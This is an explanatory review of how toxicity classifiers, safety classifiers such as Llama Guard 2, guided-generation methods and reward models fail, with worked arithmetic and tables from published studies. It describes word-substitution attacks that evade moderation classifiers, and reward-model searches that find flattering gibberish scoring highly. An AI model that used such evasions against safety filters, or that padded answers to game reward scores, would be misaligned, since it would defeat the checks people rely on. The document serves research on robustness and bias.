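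Kurita and colleagues used the lexicon to test other classifiers. They automatically changed the surface of toxic comments and measured recall, the share of toxic comments that a classifier catches. Recall fell from 82 to 34 percent for the word-weight classifier and from 91 to 60 percent for one based on BERT. In a check on 200 comments, human raters found no significant difference in toxicity between the original and altered versions. The smaller drop for BERT shows that it relied less on exact words, but it still missed a third of the comments it had previously caught. *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which replacing one insult with a synonym lowered the toxicity score from 93 percent to below 1 percent. Retraining on altered examples raised it back to 87 percent.

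These tests show that a classifier can give very different scores to two insults with the same meaning. Whatever it has learned about hostility depends on the wording of its training data.

### Identity terms and dialect

A classifier can also give high scores to words that aren't insulting. Early classifiers trained on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages gave the sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score, because words for some groups appeared disproportionately often in abusive comments in the training data.

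The arithmetic is simple. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 percent of comments are toxic, and that a group's name appears in 5 percent of toxic comments and 1 percent of harmless ones. Among comments containing the name, the share that is toxic is

(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.005 / 0.014 ≈ 36 percent.

With no other evidence, the classifier should raise its estimate that a comment is toxic from 10 to 36 percent when the group's name appears. This accurately reflects the training data, but it is unfair to everyone who mentions the group in an ordinary sentence, and it makes the classifier worse at the task its developers care about. Adding harmless comments that contain the name, until it appears in the same share of harmless comments as toxic ones, would bring the estimate back to 10 percent. Reward models also have trouble with identity terms.

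More data won't help if the labels are biased, because a classifier that reproduced them perfectly would still be wrong about which texts are offensive. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that features of African American English were correlated with toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Classifiers trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in this dialect or by people who identified themselves as African American. Sap and colleagues trace the problem to annotators' insensitivity to dialect differences, and propose making annotators aware of a tweet's dialect or its author's likely race.

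### Tracing errors to single attention heads

The experiments so far treat the classifier as a black box or use only its gradients. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, looked for the parts inside the classifier that are responsible for its mistakes. They studied attention heads, the transformer components that carry information between token positions. The versions of BERT and RoBERTa they used have 144 heads each. They trained both models on the datasets Jigsaw, which contains comments written by people, and ToxiGen, which contains GPT-3-generated statements about 13 minority groups.

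They first used gradients to find small word substitutions that changed the classifier's label. For the texts where this worked, they then set the output of one head at a time to zero and counted how many labels became correct again.

| Classifier | Edits that changed the label | Regained with one head off | Regained with five heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 67.9% | 50.5 points | 84.9 points |
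| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 32.6% | 70.4 points | 76.7 points |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 69.1% | 23.6 points | 34.1 points |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 60.8% | 23.5 points | 38.9 points |

The first column is a better measure of how vulnerable the classifiers are than the last two. Furniturewala and Zubiaga selected the texts in the last two columns because the attack had succeeded on them, so the near-zero accuracy they report applies only to those texts.

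The 70-point recovery isn't an accident of the sample, since heads chosen using half of the altered texts gave results within 1 point on the other half. The same head also mattered most for unaltered Jigsaw text. Without it, RoBERTa's accuracy on a balanced test set fell by 11.6 points. Removing any single head from the ToxiGen classifiers lowered accuracy by no more than about half a point. Furniturewala and Zubiaga suggest that Jigsaw's toxic comments have a more predictable vocabulary, which one head can largely handle, while the subtler statements in ToxiGen require many heads.

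But these results overstate how well switching off a head works as a defense. Only 7.9 percent of the attacked Jigsaw comments were toxic, so most of the altered texts were harmless comments that the edits had pushed over to "toxic". Furniturewala and Zubiaga repeated the test with different proportions, switching off two heads in RoBERTa. Recovery was 87 points when 10 percent of the altered texts were toxic, 49 points at 50 percent, and 10 points at 90 percent. This is almost exactly what we'd expect if switching off the heads corrected about 97 percent of the harmless comments and practically none of the toxic ones.

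The effect on unaltered text fits this explanation. Without the heads, accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points at Jigsaw's natural proportions, but by 36.9 points when 90 percent of the comments were toxic. As Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude, the heads detect toxicity specifically. Without them, RoBERTa labels fewer comments toxic, which reduces false positives but misses more abuse.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga's comparison of demographic groups needs the same caution. With two attention heads turned off as a repair, BERT regained 67 points overall on Jigsaw. It regained 100 points on comments about intellectual or learning disabilities, 90 for Hindus and 82 for Buddhists, but 57.5 for white people and 49.7 for Black people. The three highest figures each come from fewer than 30 altered comments. On ToxiGen, recovery was highest for statements about Native Americans (41 points with BERT and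 43 with RoBERTa) and lowest for statements about Chinese people (9.8 points). Furniturewala and Zubiaga interpret these differences as unequal vulnerability, but the figures measure how much the repair helped each group, not how often the edits succeeded in the first place. On Jigsaw, the repair helps mainly harmless comments, so a group could show a low recovery because more of its altered comments were toxic.

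Llama Guard 2 is a safety classifier that Meta built from a language model with 8 billion parameters and released in 2024. It generates "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token. Its accuracy on ToxiGen was 69 percent, and edits tailored to it succeeded in 80 percent of 2,000 attempts, a higher rate than for any of the four smaller classifiers. Its weak points differed from those of BERT and RoBERTa. On ToxiGen, only 8 to 15 percent of the edits made for those two models also worked on Llama Guard 2, though the figure was 31 to 42 percent among toxic statements.

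Switching off one head near the input raised Llama Guard 2's accuracy on successfully altered texts from 3.3 to 40.6 percent. None of the ten heads most involved in these errors was among the ten most important for unaltered text, whereas the two groups overlapped in the Jigsaw classifiers. Switching off the head might therefore fix errors with less harm to accuracy on ordinary text, but Furniturewala and Zubiaga didn't measure that effect.

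### Does a decisive word mean that the concept is missing?

The trigger results don't establish that these classifiers only react to words and have no concept of sentiment or toxicity. Suppose a trigger lowers the logit by 4, whatever review follows it. A review with a logit of 3 then becomes negative, and one with a logit of 5 stays positive. The drop in accuracy measures how many reviews have logits below 4, not how the classifier arrived at those logits. A network that handled every ordinary review perfectly could have the same weakness.

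Arockiaraj and colleagues list several reviews that the classifier labeled positive despite the trigger "irredeemably disgusting garbage", including one that begins "corny, schmaltzy and predictable, but still manages to be kind of heartwarming". If the classifier only added up word weights, this review should be easy to flip, since it is already full of criticism. The researchers suspect that the network gives more weight to what comes after "but" or "still". They looked at only a handful of examples, but if they're right, the network has learned something about how reviewers structure an argument.

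Arockiaraj and colleagues repeatedly searched for new triggers and retrained the classifier on reviews that contained them. After 100 rounds, accuracy on negative reviews under attack had risen from 3 to 49 percent (the paper's abstract gives the starting value as 12), with no loss on ordinary reviews. Part of the weakness therefore came from a gap in the training data, although about half the attacks still worked.

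A more direct test changes the meaning while keeping the vocabulary. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) introduced 29 functional tests for hate speech classifiers, and *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the approach to ten languages. The tests include harmless sentences that share words with hateful ones, such as replies that quote abuse to condemn it. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives a simple example, in which a classifier should flag "I hate women" but not "I hate pizza".

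A classifier can pass that pair without using word order. It could give "hate" and "women" a weight of 1 each, give every other word 0, and flag anything above 1.5. It would also correctly accept "I love women". A harder pair is "I hate women, not racists" and "I hate racists, not women". Both sentences contain the same words, so any sum of word weights gives them the same score, and a classifier that separates them must be using word order. Quoted abuse is nearly as hard, because a reply that quotes an abusive message contains every word of it. Röttger and colleagues found critical weaknesses in two commercial systems and in transformer models that were close to the best available in 2020. Those results are too old to be a guide to current systems, but the test still works on any classifier.

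The evidence for a lexical shortcut is stronger in natural language inference. Wallace and colleagues found that putting "nobody" in front of the hypothesis made a classifier label 99.4 percent of entailed sentences as contradictions. "Nobody" had the highest PMI for "contradiction" in the training data, and other high-PMI words taken straight from the data also worked. "TV" reduced accuracy on entailed sentences to 1.5 percent. The classifier's responses to both words are partly defensible, because "nobody" often reverses a statement and adding a television may add something the premise doesn't support. The clearest evidence of a shortcut is that classifiers given only the hypothesis reached 67 percent accuracy with three possible labels, in earlier work that Singla and colleagues cite. Since the label is about how the two sentences relate, most of that success must come from habits in how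 annotators worded their hypotheses.

A classifier may rely on a shortcut even if researchers can't find a trigger that exploits it. Wallace and colleagues could rarely use a trigger to change another label to "entailment". They suspect that the classifiers associate entailment with words that appear in both sentences, and a fixed trigger can't match the words of every premise.

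## What happens when a classifier steers text generation too strongly?

The searches described so far can return any string of tokens. Guided generation instead starts from a language model, which already writes readable text, and uses a classifier to steer that text toward an attribute such as "positive" or "not toxic". Gentle steering usually makes the attribute more common and keeps the text fluent, but strong steering can make the text repetitive or barely readable, and past some point the attribute may become less common.

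### Combining a language model with a classifier

Let p(x) be the probability that the language model gives to a text x, and let p(a | x) be the classifier's probability that x has the attribute a. Guided generation tries to sample from

p(x) · p(a | x)^γ,

rescaled so that the probabilities of all texts sum to 1. The exponent γ is the guidance strength. At γ = 0 the classifier has no effect. At γ = 1, if the classifier is accurate, the result is what the language model would write if it wrote only texts with the attribute. Above 1, the classifier counts for more than it should by the rules of probability.

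Here is an example with invented numbers, for three continuations of "The film was":

| Continuation | Language model | Classifier ("positive") | Result at γ = 1 | Result at γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| too long | 0.60 | 0.2 | 35% | 0.3% |
| fun in places | 0.35 | 0.5 | 51% | 19% |
| a joyous, radiant triumph | 0.05 | 0.99 | 14% | 81% |

At γ = 5, the third continuation has a weight of 0.05 × 0.99⁵ = 0.048, compared with 0.35 × 0.5⁵ = 0.011 for the second and 0.0002 for the first. The continuation that was least likely under the language model now appears about four times out of five.

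In logarithms, the rule is log p(x) + γ log p(a | x), which makes the same kind of trade-off as the fluency penalty that Thompson and colleagues used in their searches. Strong guidance corresponds to a small fluency penalty. However, guided generation samples text according to the rule instead of searching for the text that maximizes it.

A program that followed the rule exactly would rarely produce gibberish. A classifier's probability can't exceed 1, so at γ = 5, raising a text's score from 0.99 to the maximum adds only about 5 percent to its weight. An ordinary ten-token string with a perplexity of 40 has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶ under the language model, while a gibberish one with a perplexity of 10,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. If the classifier scores the ordinary string 0.9 and the gibberish 1, the gibberish becomes likelier only when (1/0.9)^γ exceeds 10²⁴, which takes a γ of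 about 525. Gibberish strings far outnumber ordinary ones, but a good language model gives them very little probability in total.

The exact rule can still favor unusual text, as the table shows. But if text becomes incoherent at a strength of 5, the program's approximation of the rule is a likely cause. Every practical method has to approximate the rule, because exact sampling would require scoring every possible text.

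### Changing the hidden states

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, apply the push inside the language model. Their method, PPLM, leaves the weights of GPT-2 alone and changes the vectors that the model has stored for the text so far. For each new token, the program does the following:

1. Run the language model and compute log p(a | x) from its hidden states.
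2. Move the stored vectors a small step along the gradient that raises this value, and repeat 3 to 10 times.
3. Run the model again from the changed vectors and sample the next token.

The attribute model can be very small. For a topic it can be a list of words, and for sentiment it is a single layer with about a thousand parameters. When the researchers steered a text beginning "The potato" toward negative sentiment, GPT-2 generated a passage that described the potato as "a pretty bad idea" and discussed its health dangers. With positive steering, it generated a passage about a favorite recipe.

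Dathathri and colleagues warn that without further measures the method soon produces "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples", so they added three safeguards. The first is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the new next-token probabilities have moved from the original ones. The second blends the two sets of probabilities. If p is a token's original probability and q its probability after the push, the program samples in proportion to

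q^0.9 · p^0.1,

where the first exponent can range from 0.8 to 0.95. Suppose the push raises a token to q = 0.5 although the original model gave it one chance in ten billion. The blend is then 0.054, compared with 0.5 for a token that both versions rate at 0.5. This is only a ninefold reduction for a token that the original model would practically never choose, so the blend is a fairly weak brake. The third safeguard discards samples that repeat too many words or phrases.

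PPLM pushes harder than the rule suggests because of how it scales the gradient. As a classifier approaches certainty, its gradient shrinks, which would normally make the steps smaller. PPLM divides the gradient by a power of its own length, and if that power is 1, every step has the same length however certain the classifier is. The KL penalty then has to limit how far the steering changes the text.

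Dathathri and colleagues report that text generated with the safeguards on was fluent and had the intended attributes, according to both human and automatic evaluations. It matched and often beat the output of models that other researchers had retrained for the same purpose.

### Reweighting the next token

A program can also change only the probabilities of the next token, without changing the hidden states. In *FUDGE* (2021), the classifier reads the unfinished text with each candidate token added and estimates the probability that the finished text will have the desired attribute. The program multiplies the candidate's original probability by this estimate. For example, "boring" may be a good choice after "The film was never" in a positive review, although a classifier that reacts to single words would penalize it.

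*GeDi* (2020) builds the classifier from a second language model that takes a label, such as "positive" or "negative", at the start of the text. If both labels are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

p(positive | x) = p(x | positive) / (p(x | positive) + p(x | negative)).

Suppose the second model predicts "wonderful" as the first word with probability 0.02 under the positive label and 0.001 under the negative one. The probability of "positive" given that word is then 0.02/(0.02 + 0.001), or 95 percent. Running the model once per label scores the whole vocabulary, whereas an ordinary classifier must be run separately for every candidate token. Language models tend to be worse classifiers than networks built for classification, so *GeDi* adds a classification loss to the usual prediction loss during training.

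When γ = 1 and the classifier is accurate, choosing tokens this way gives the same distribution as applying the rule to whole texts. At other values of γ, the two distributions differ because the program rescales the probabilities at every token instead of once at the end.

Choosing one token at a time also helps explain why strongly guided text tends to repeat attribute words. If "wonderful" raised the score at one position, it may raise it at the next one too. Once a classifier's score is at 0.99, another such word can barely raise it, but the scores of some attribute models never level off. With PPLM's word lists, for example, the gradient favors a listed word at the next position no matter how many the text already contains.

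### Detoxification and human judgment

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) compared three ways of making a 1.4-billion-parameter language model less toxic. The first was PPLM. The second removed toxic documents from the training data. The third generated up to four continuations, stopping at the first one to which a BERT classifier assigned a very low probability of being toxic. If none qualified, it kept the least toxic of the four.

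For each prompt, the model wrote 25 continuations of 20 tokens, and Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity classifier, scored them. The table gives the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 87% | 44% |
| PPLM | 76% | 25% |
| Strictest filter on the training data | 41% | 17% |
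| Filter on the output | 31% | 5% |
| Both filters | 8% | 1% |
| Both filters and PPLM | 8% | 1% |

Steering with PPLM reduced toxicity much less than choosing among a few ordinary samples did. When both filters were in place, adding steering did not change these rounded figures.

Welbl and colleagues then asked people to rate the continuations. Average human-rated toxicity fell along with the automatic score, so the methods weren't just lowering the Perspective score. But when a text still scored high after strong detoxification, the raters often didn't consider it toxic.

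Selection probably explains part of this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Perspective flags 110 continuations of the unmodified model, of which 100 are toxic and 10 are harmless. A second classifier will catch most of the clear abuse but may not make the same mistakes as Perspective. If it removes 95 of the toxic continuations and 2 of the harmless ones, 13 flagged texts remain, and 8 of them are harmless. False alarms have risen from 9 to 62 percent of flagged texts, although Perspective hasn't changed. Pushing the score down further would mostly remove harmless text, so the automatic measure becomes less useful as the methods improve.

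Some false alarms come from how the text is tested. Cutting a text off after 20 tokens can split a longer word and leave "ass" at the end, which a toxicity classifier may flag. The Perspective classifier was also trained on online comments and wasn't built for language-model output.

Detoxification also made the models worse at predicting text in general, and the decline was larger for text about marginalized groups and in their dialects. The classifiers' bias against identity terms and African American English carries over to the generator, which can become less able to say something positive about these groups.

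### Guidance without a classifier

Classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced for image generation in 2022, uses the generator itself as the classifier. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a text x goes with a condition c, such as a prompt, is proportional to p(x | c) / p(x). Putting this in place of p(a | x) in the rule gives

p(x | c)^γ / p(x)^(γ − 1).

In *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) apply this to ordinary language models. Their program runs the model with and without the prompt at each token and computes

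log p(token) + γ · (log p(token | prompt) − log p(token)).

At γ = 1 this is ordinary prompted generation. Above 1, the program exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. It uses no separate classifier, so classifier errors can't affect it, but it now depends on the ratio between two predictions, which can be very large for rare tokens. Suppose an ordinary token has a probability of 0.5 with the prompt and 0.4 without it, while a rare topical token has 0.01 with the prompt and 0.0001 without it. At γ = 1 the ordinary token is 50 times as likely as the rare one. At γ = 2 the rare token is more likely, with a weight of 1 against 0.625, and at γ = 3 it is 128 times as likely.

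With the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France", Sanchez and colleagues found that at three steps, the five tokens that gained most were all forms of "dragon". The text stayed readable because a token can gain a lot and still be unlikely.

The effect of stronger guidance depended on the task. A small code-writing model solved 11.0 percent of 164 Python tasks on the first attempt without guidance, 11.8 percent at γ = 1.1 and 8.6 percent at γ = 2. With 100 attempts per task, it did worse at every strength above 1, because guidance makes the attempts more alike. At γ = 2, the share of tasks it solved fell from 22.0 to 17.6 percent. On arithmetic problems, strong guidance still produced answers in the right format, but more of them were wrong.

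People preferred fairly strong guidance for style. Sanchez and colleagues gave the chatbot GPT4All instructions such as to write a sad response, and used its default instruction in place of the empty prompt. At γ = 3, 75 percent of votes favored the guided answer for following the instruction. Relevance to the user's question did not decline until γ = 4. In one example at γ = 5, the chatbot was told to respond enthusiastically to a question about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and began "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!"

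### Diffusion language models

A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, in no fixed order, so guidance can affect the whole text before most of its words exist. *Commitment Before Realization* (Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys, 2026) tested classifier-free guidance on one such model, LLaDA, using 13 tasks with 200 prompts each. The paper's guidance weight w is 0 for ordinary generation with the prompt, so γ = 1 + w.

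They measured fluency on seven of the tasks, using perplexity under GPT-2. These are five of the seven:

| Task | Perplexity at w = 0 | at w = 0.5 | at w = 4 | Success at w = 0 | at w = 0.5 | at w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include 3 keywords | 43 | 32 | 124 | 69% | 86% | 77% |
| Include 10 keywords | 40 | 32 | 128 | 38% | 64% | 63% |
| Required length | 255 | 121 | 1,364 | 33% | 88% | 57% |
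| Required sentiment | 84 | 31 | 132 | 59% | 67% | 58% |
| Several constraints | 75 | 35 | 130 | 60% | 80% | 79% |

On all seven tasks, perplexity was lowest at w = 0.5, and by w = 4 it had risen to between 3.6 and 11.2 times that minimum. A little guidance therefore made the text more predictable than no guidance did. This may be partly due to a loss of variety, since Sanchez and colleagues found that guidance concentrates probability on fewer tokens. Repetition does not easily explain the later rise, because repeated phrases usually lower perplexity. The rise suggests that strong guidance also makes the model choose improbable words.

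At w = 4, success was below its best level on all seven tasks, but on every task except sentiment it was still higher than without guidance (w = 0). Sentiment success was 58 percent at w = 4 and 59 percent without guidance. For a user who only needs the keywords, w = 4 is still better than no guidance, but a weight between 0 and 4 gives more success and far better text.

These averages combine prompts that responded very differently to guidance. Across all 13 tasks, 62 percent of prompts gained from guidance at some weight, and 23 percent already succeeded without it. Another 9 percent did clearly worse at w = 4 and had no compensating gain at a lower weight.

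The timing of guidance matters as well as its strength. Zhou and colleagues turned guidance off partway through generation, at a point they estimated for each prompt. On all 13 tasks, the success rate was no more than 3 percentage points below that of full guidance, and on the sentiment task it rose from 66.6 to 70.8 percent. Among the sentiment prompts where guidance was turned off early, perplexity fell from 55 to 35, because the later guidance had been damaging text whose sentiment was already set.

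Zhou and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter*, compared schedules that change the weight during generation. One task was to rewrite negative reviews as positive ones:

| Schedule | Classified as positive | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 32.8% | 137 |
| Rising steadily | 38.0% | 301 |
| Falling steadily | 27.0% | 99 |
| Learned (average of sampled schedules) | 40.2% | 110 |

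The rising schedule changed the sentiment more often but more than doubled the perplexity. In the other direction, from positive to negative, it raised perplexity from 185 to 346 without any gain, since 99 percent of the rewrites already succeeded. The learned schedule applied strong conditioning at first and then reduced it. It did well on both measures, but the comparison favors it because its training reward combined a control score with perplexity. Zhou and Van de Cruys list repeated tokens and reduced fluency under strong conditioning as remaining weaknesses of these models, even with learned schedules.

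Other diffusion models work on embeddings and convert them to tokens at the end. Buzzard (2025), in *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models*, trained one to paraphrase questions. As the guidance strength rose above 1, quality first improved and then dropped. Near the end of generation, the predictions with and without the source question often lie close to the same token, so the difference between them is mostly error, and guidance multiplies that error. Suppose one number in the correct embedding is 1.00, and the model predicts 1.02 with the question and 0.98 without it. With a strength of 2.5, the guided value is 0.98 + 2.5 × 0.04 = 1.08, so the error grows from 0.02 to 0.08. Buzzard found that a constant strength of 2.5 left the final vectors relatively far from any token's embedding. Gradually reducing the strength toward zero brought them as close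 as they were without guidance.

### Classifier failures and generator failures

Strong guidance can fail because the classifier gives the wrong score or because the guidance pushes the generator away from text it can write well. In the first case, a classifier that relies on particular words might give a high score to a review full of superlatives that says nothing favorable about the film. In the second, the review might be clearly favorable but hardly readable. A low success rate or a strange sample isn't enough to tell which failure occurred, but some experiments can distinguish them.

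Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, tested two classifiers on the same generator, a diffusion model that produces single numbers clustered around −1 and 1. From the same starting noise, samples followed entirely different paths under the two classifiers. With the weaker one, at a guidance strength of 1, a fair number of samples meant for one cluster ended up in the other. Zhao and Schwing conclude that guided output can be arbitrarily bad if the classifier is misleading enough. Greater strength also pushed samples away from the boundary between the classes. If this carries over to reviews, mixed opinions would be the first to disappear.

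Filtering is another way to isolate the classifier's effect. It chooses the best of four ordinary samples, so it can't produce text that the language model wouldn't have generated anyway. So if harmless comments about some group keep disappearing, the classifier is responsible.

The clearest evidence that the problem lies in the generator comes from tasks that a program can score without error, such as checking whether a text contains three given words. Success on that task falls from 86 to 77 percent as guidance becomes stronger, and a mistaken classifier can't be the reason. The gain from switching guidance off early also supports this explanation, because the condition stays the same and only the guidance stops.

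Text can also pass a correct check more often as its quality falls. One of Zhou and colleagues' tasks was to write without commas. When they sped up the guided model by filling in 16 tokens at a time, the text got worse, but success rose from 80 to 99 percent because degraded text easily avoids commas.

The two failures can also reinforce each other. When a strong push makes the text unlike anything in the classifier's training data, the classifier's scores become less reliable, and the next push is based on those scores. PPLM's penalty for leaving the original model's distribution helps with both problems, as does the similar penalty developers use when training a model against a reward score.

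## Which single words do reward models score highest and lowest?

Developers use a reward model's scores to change a language model's weights, which affects the language model more permanently than guidance does. Researchers used ten reward models to score one-word answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Eight of them gave their highest score to a form of the word "love". The lowest-scoring answers were violent words, slurs, fragments of computer code and names for groups of people.

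### Training on pairwise preferences

Developers usually start from an existing language model and train it to output a single number instead of a next token. The preference formula given earlier, known as the Bradley-Terry formula, turns the scores of a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b into a predicted probability P that people prefer a. Training minimizes the average of −log P over all the pairs in the preference data. The slope of this loss with respect to the score difference has size 1 − P, which measures how hard a pair pushes the two scores apart:

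| r(a) − r(b) | P | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Training changes a reward model mainly through pairs of answers that it ranks wrongly or barely ranks correctly. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so scores for different prompts or from different models are not directly comparable. Very few tokens appear in the training data as complete answers, so a reward model's score for a one-token answer is nearly always an extrapolation.

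### Scoring the whole vocabulary

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten open reward models from the public leaderboard RewardBench. The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were built on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3 family. The researchers scored every token in each vocabulary, about 256,000 for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama, as the complete answer to the "greatest thing" question. This exhaustive scoring finds the true maximum and minimum among one-token answers, which a search over longer strings can't guarantee.

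Two of the models come from the same developer, who trained them on the same preference data:

| | Built on Gemma (2 billion parameters) | Built on Llama (3 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Among the highest | LOVE, felicity, sonder, Wonder, HOPE | freedom, LOVE, LIFE, imagination, Opportunity |
| Among the lowest | words for rape and murder, "Hitler", slurs, "blacks" | .assertFalse, homosexuals, jihadists, .startswith |
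| Approximate range of scores | −9.6 to 4.6 | −11.4 to 3.4 |

The writer John Koenig coined "sonder" in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. "Sonder" is also a German prefix meaning "special", so the model may not be responding to Koenig's word.

The order of the highest-scoring words means little. In the Llama-based model, "freedom" scores only 0.11 points more than "LOVE", so the formula predicts that "freedom" would be preferred 53 percent of the time. The gap between "freedom" and "homosexuals" is 14.7 points, which implies odds of more than two million to one, a figure that no realistic number of human judgments could support.

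Christian and colleagues suggest that the violent words and slurs at the bottom of the Gemma-based list reflect training for harmlessness, and the code at the bottom of the Llama-based list reflects training for helpfulness. But both models were trained on the same preference data, so a difference in what the annotators wanted can't explain the contrast. Part of the contrast comes from the models' different vocabularies. Among tokens that both vocabularies contain, the Llama-based model gives its lowest scores to a mixture of code and words such as "murderers" and "shootings", and its very lowest to "homosexual".

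The researchers attribute the low scores for identity terms to training data in which these words appear too often in rejected answers, the same kind of imbalance that causes errors in toxicity classifiers. Other harmless words also score low. One Llama-based model gives very low scores to "Venezuela" and "Crimea", and another to both "Democrats" and "Republicans". These are topics on which a chatbot can easily give an answer that people reject.

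Even some of the highest-scoring tokens are odd. One model gives its second-highest score to the control token that marks the end of a text, and its top 20 includes "InterruptedException", a programming term.

### Asking for the worst thing

All ten models have positively skewed scores, meaning most tokens score low and a few score far above the rest. In the Llama-based model from the table, "freedom" scores 6.3 standard deviations above the average for tokens in both vocabularies, while "homosexual" scores only 2.6 below it.

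The researchers also compared the scores with published ratings of how positive or negative words are. Positive words scored higher, as they should for this question. In eight of the ten models, scores differed more between mildly and strongly positive words than between mildly and strongly negative ones. When the question asked for the "worst" thing, negative words scored higher. Scores then differed more between mildly and strongly negative words on average, though only in five of the ten models.

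Christian and colleagues compare this to framing effects, in which people pay more attention to good features when choosing an option and to bad features when rejecting one. They suggest that asking annotators which answer is better, and never which is worse, may leave reward models less able to tell bad answers apart. This is plausible, but they did not train models on "which is worse" judgments to test it.

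Many tokens score low on both the "best" and "worst" questions, even though the questions ask for opposites, and a few score high on both, including "subjective", "depends" and "impossible". Adding the two scores shows which answers a model favors or penalizes regardless of the question. In the Gemma-based model from the table, the lowest sums include "jewish", "Africans", "blacks" and "Asians". The low scores on both questions look like a penalty for mentioning these groups at all, which Christian and colleagues call linguistic erasure. If the model had merely learned to associate the groups with bad things, it should score their names highly as answers to the "worst" question.

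Subtracting the "worst" score from the "best" score removes most of this general penalty. The difference is highest for words such as "joy", "happiness" and "kindness" in most models, and for "pizza" in one. It is lowest for words such as "war", "cancer" and "cruelty". This ranking is much closer to an ordinary scale from good to bad than either list of raw scores, so a strange lowest-scoring word for one question doesn't mean that the model can't tell good things from bad.

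Common words also tend to score higher than rare ones. Because common words tend to be more positive, the researchers controlled for sentiment. For the "best" question, common words scored higher in all ten models before this control but in only two after it. The number fell from eight to five for "greatest" and rose from seven to eight for "worst". A frequency bias therefore seems likely for the "worst" question, but the evidence is much weaker for the other two.

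### Comparison with human rankings

For a human baseline, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two items from Wikipedia and asks which they rank higher. Its 12,515 users had made 1.8 million comparisons among about 7,500 items. They had the reward models score each of these items as an answer to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

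Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.29 between human and model rankings and 0.55 between two different models. Ignoring ties, a model therefore agreed with the human ranking on about 65 percent of pairs and with another model on about 78 percent.

| Item | Human rank | Average model rank |
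|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Breathing | 16.5 | 321 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Computer | 95.5 | 1,352.5 |
| Black people | about 203 | 6,591 |

"Unconditional love" ranked first in five models, "Sports bra" in one and "Gödel, Escher, Bach" in another. "The Holocaust" was last in the human ranking, but most models ranked it much higher.

The figure of 0.29 is hard to interpret as a measure of error. Visitors to the website aren't a representative sample, they see pictures, and the question "Which do you rank higher?" doesn't specify a criterion. Some items had appeared in only six comparisons. The agreement of 0.55 between models avoids these problems because the models all scored the same text. It shows that reward models with good benchmark results can still disagree about more than a fifth of pairs.

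The low rank of "Black people" fits the findings of *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), which examined how reward models score full opinions on controversial topics. The models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and sometimes systematically rewarded harmful stereotypes. Prompting them to favor a particular group's preferences was not enough to solve the problem.

### Longer answers

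Christian and colleagues used a version of GCG to search for the multi-token answers that the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-based model scored highest and lowest. The highest-scoring two- and three-token answers to the "greatest thing" question were still "LIFE" and "LOVE", with a full stop or the asterisks that mark bold text added. One such version of "LIFE" scored 9.4, almost 5 points more than "LOVE" alone. By the formula, adding punctuation and formatting made more difference than replacing "LOVE" with any of the other top 20 words.

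For longer answers, the researchers dropped "in one word" from the question. One search for the best thing ever started from a row of x's and returned a string that began "Ultimate answer & undervalued", included "authentic Love" and ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" The string scored 9.7. Another search, for the worst thing ever, returned a string ending "This famous response WINS!"

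The longer strings are ungrammatical, but most of their words are readable and many are relevant. They also contain things that don't fit in a single word, such as compliments to the user, claims about the quality of the answer, and remarks that the question is subjective. A reward model scores whole responses, and people may well prefer friendly, confident ones, so the search seems to have found exaggerated versions of these qualities.

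The low end changed more with length. This model's lowest single tokens were slurs or related to violence, but its lowest long strings were almost entirely code fragments and control tokens, with scores down to −17. "Jews" still appeared in some of the lowest two- and three-token answers to both the "greatest" and "worst" questions. The researchers ran only a few of these searches, on one model, and did not prove that any string had the highest or lowest possible score. A more systematic test is needed to determine whether long gibberish can outscore a good answer.

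### What reward models inherit from their base models

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" suggests that the base model affects a reward model's values, but the ten models were a poor test of this. The three highest on the leaderboard were large Gemma-based models and the next six were based on Llama, so differences between the families could also reflect size or quality.

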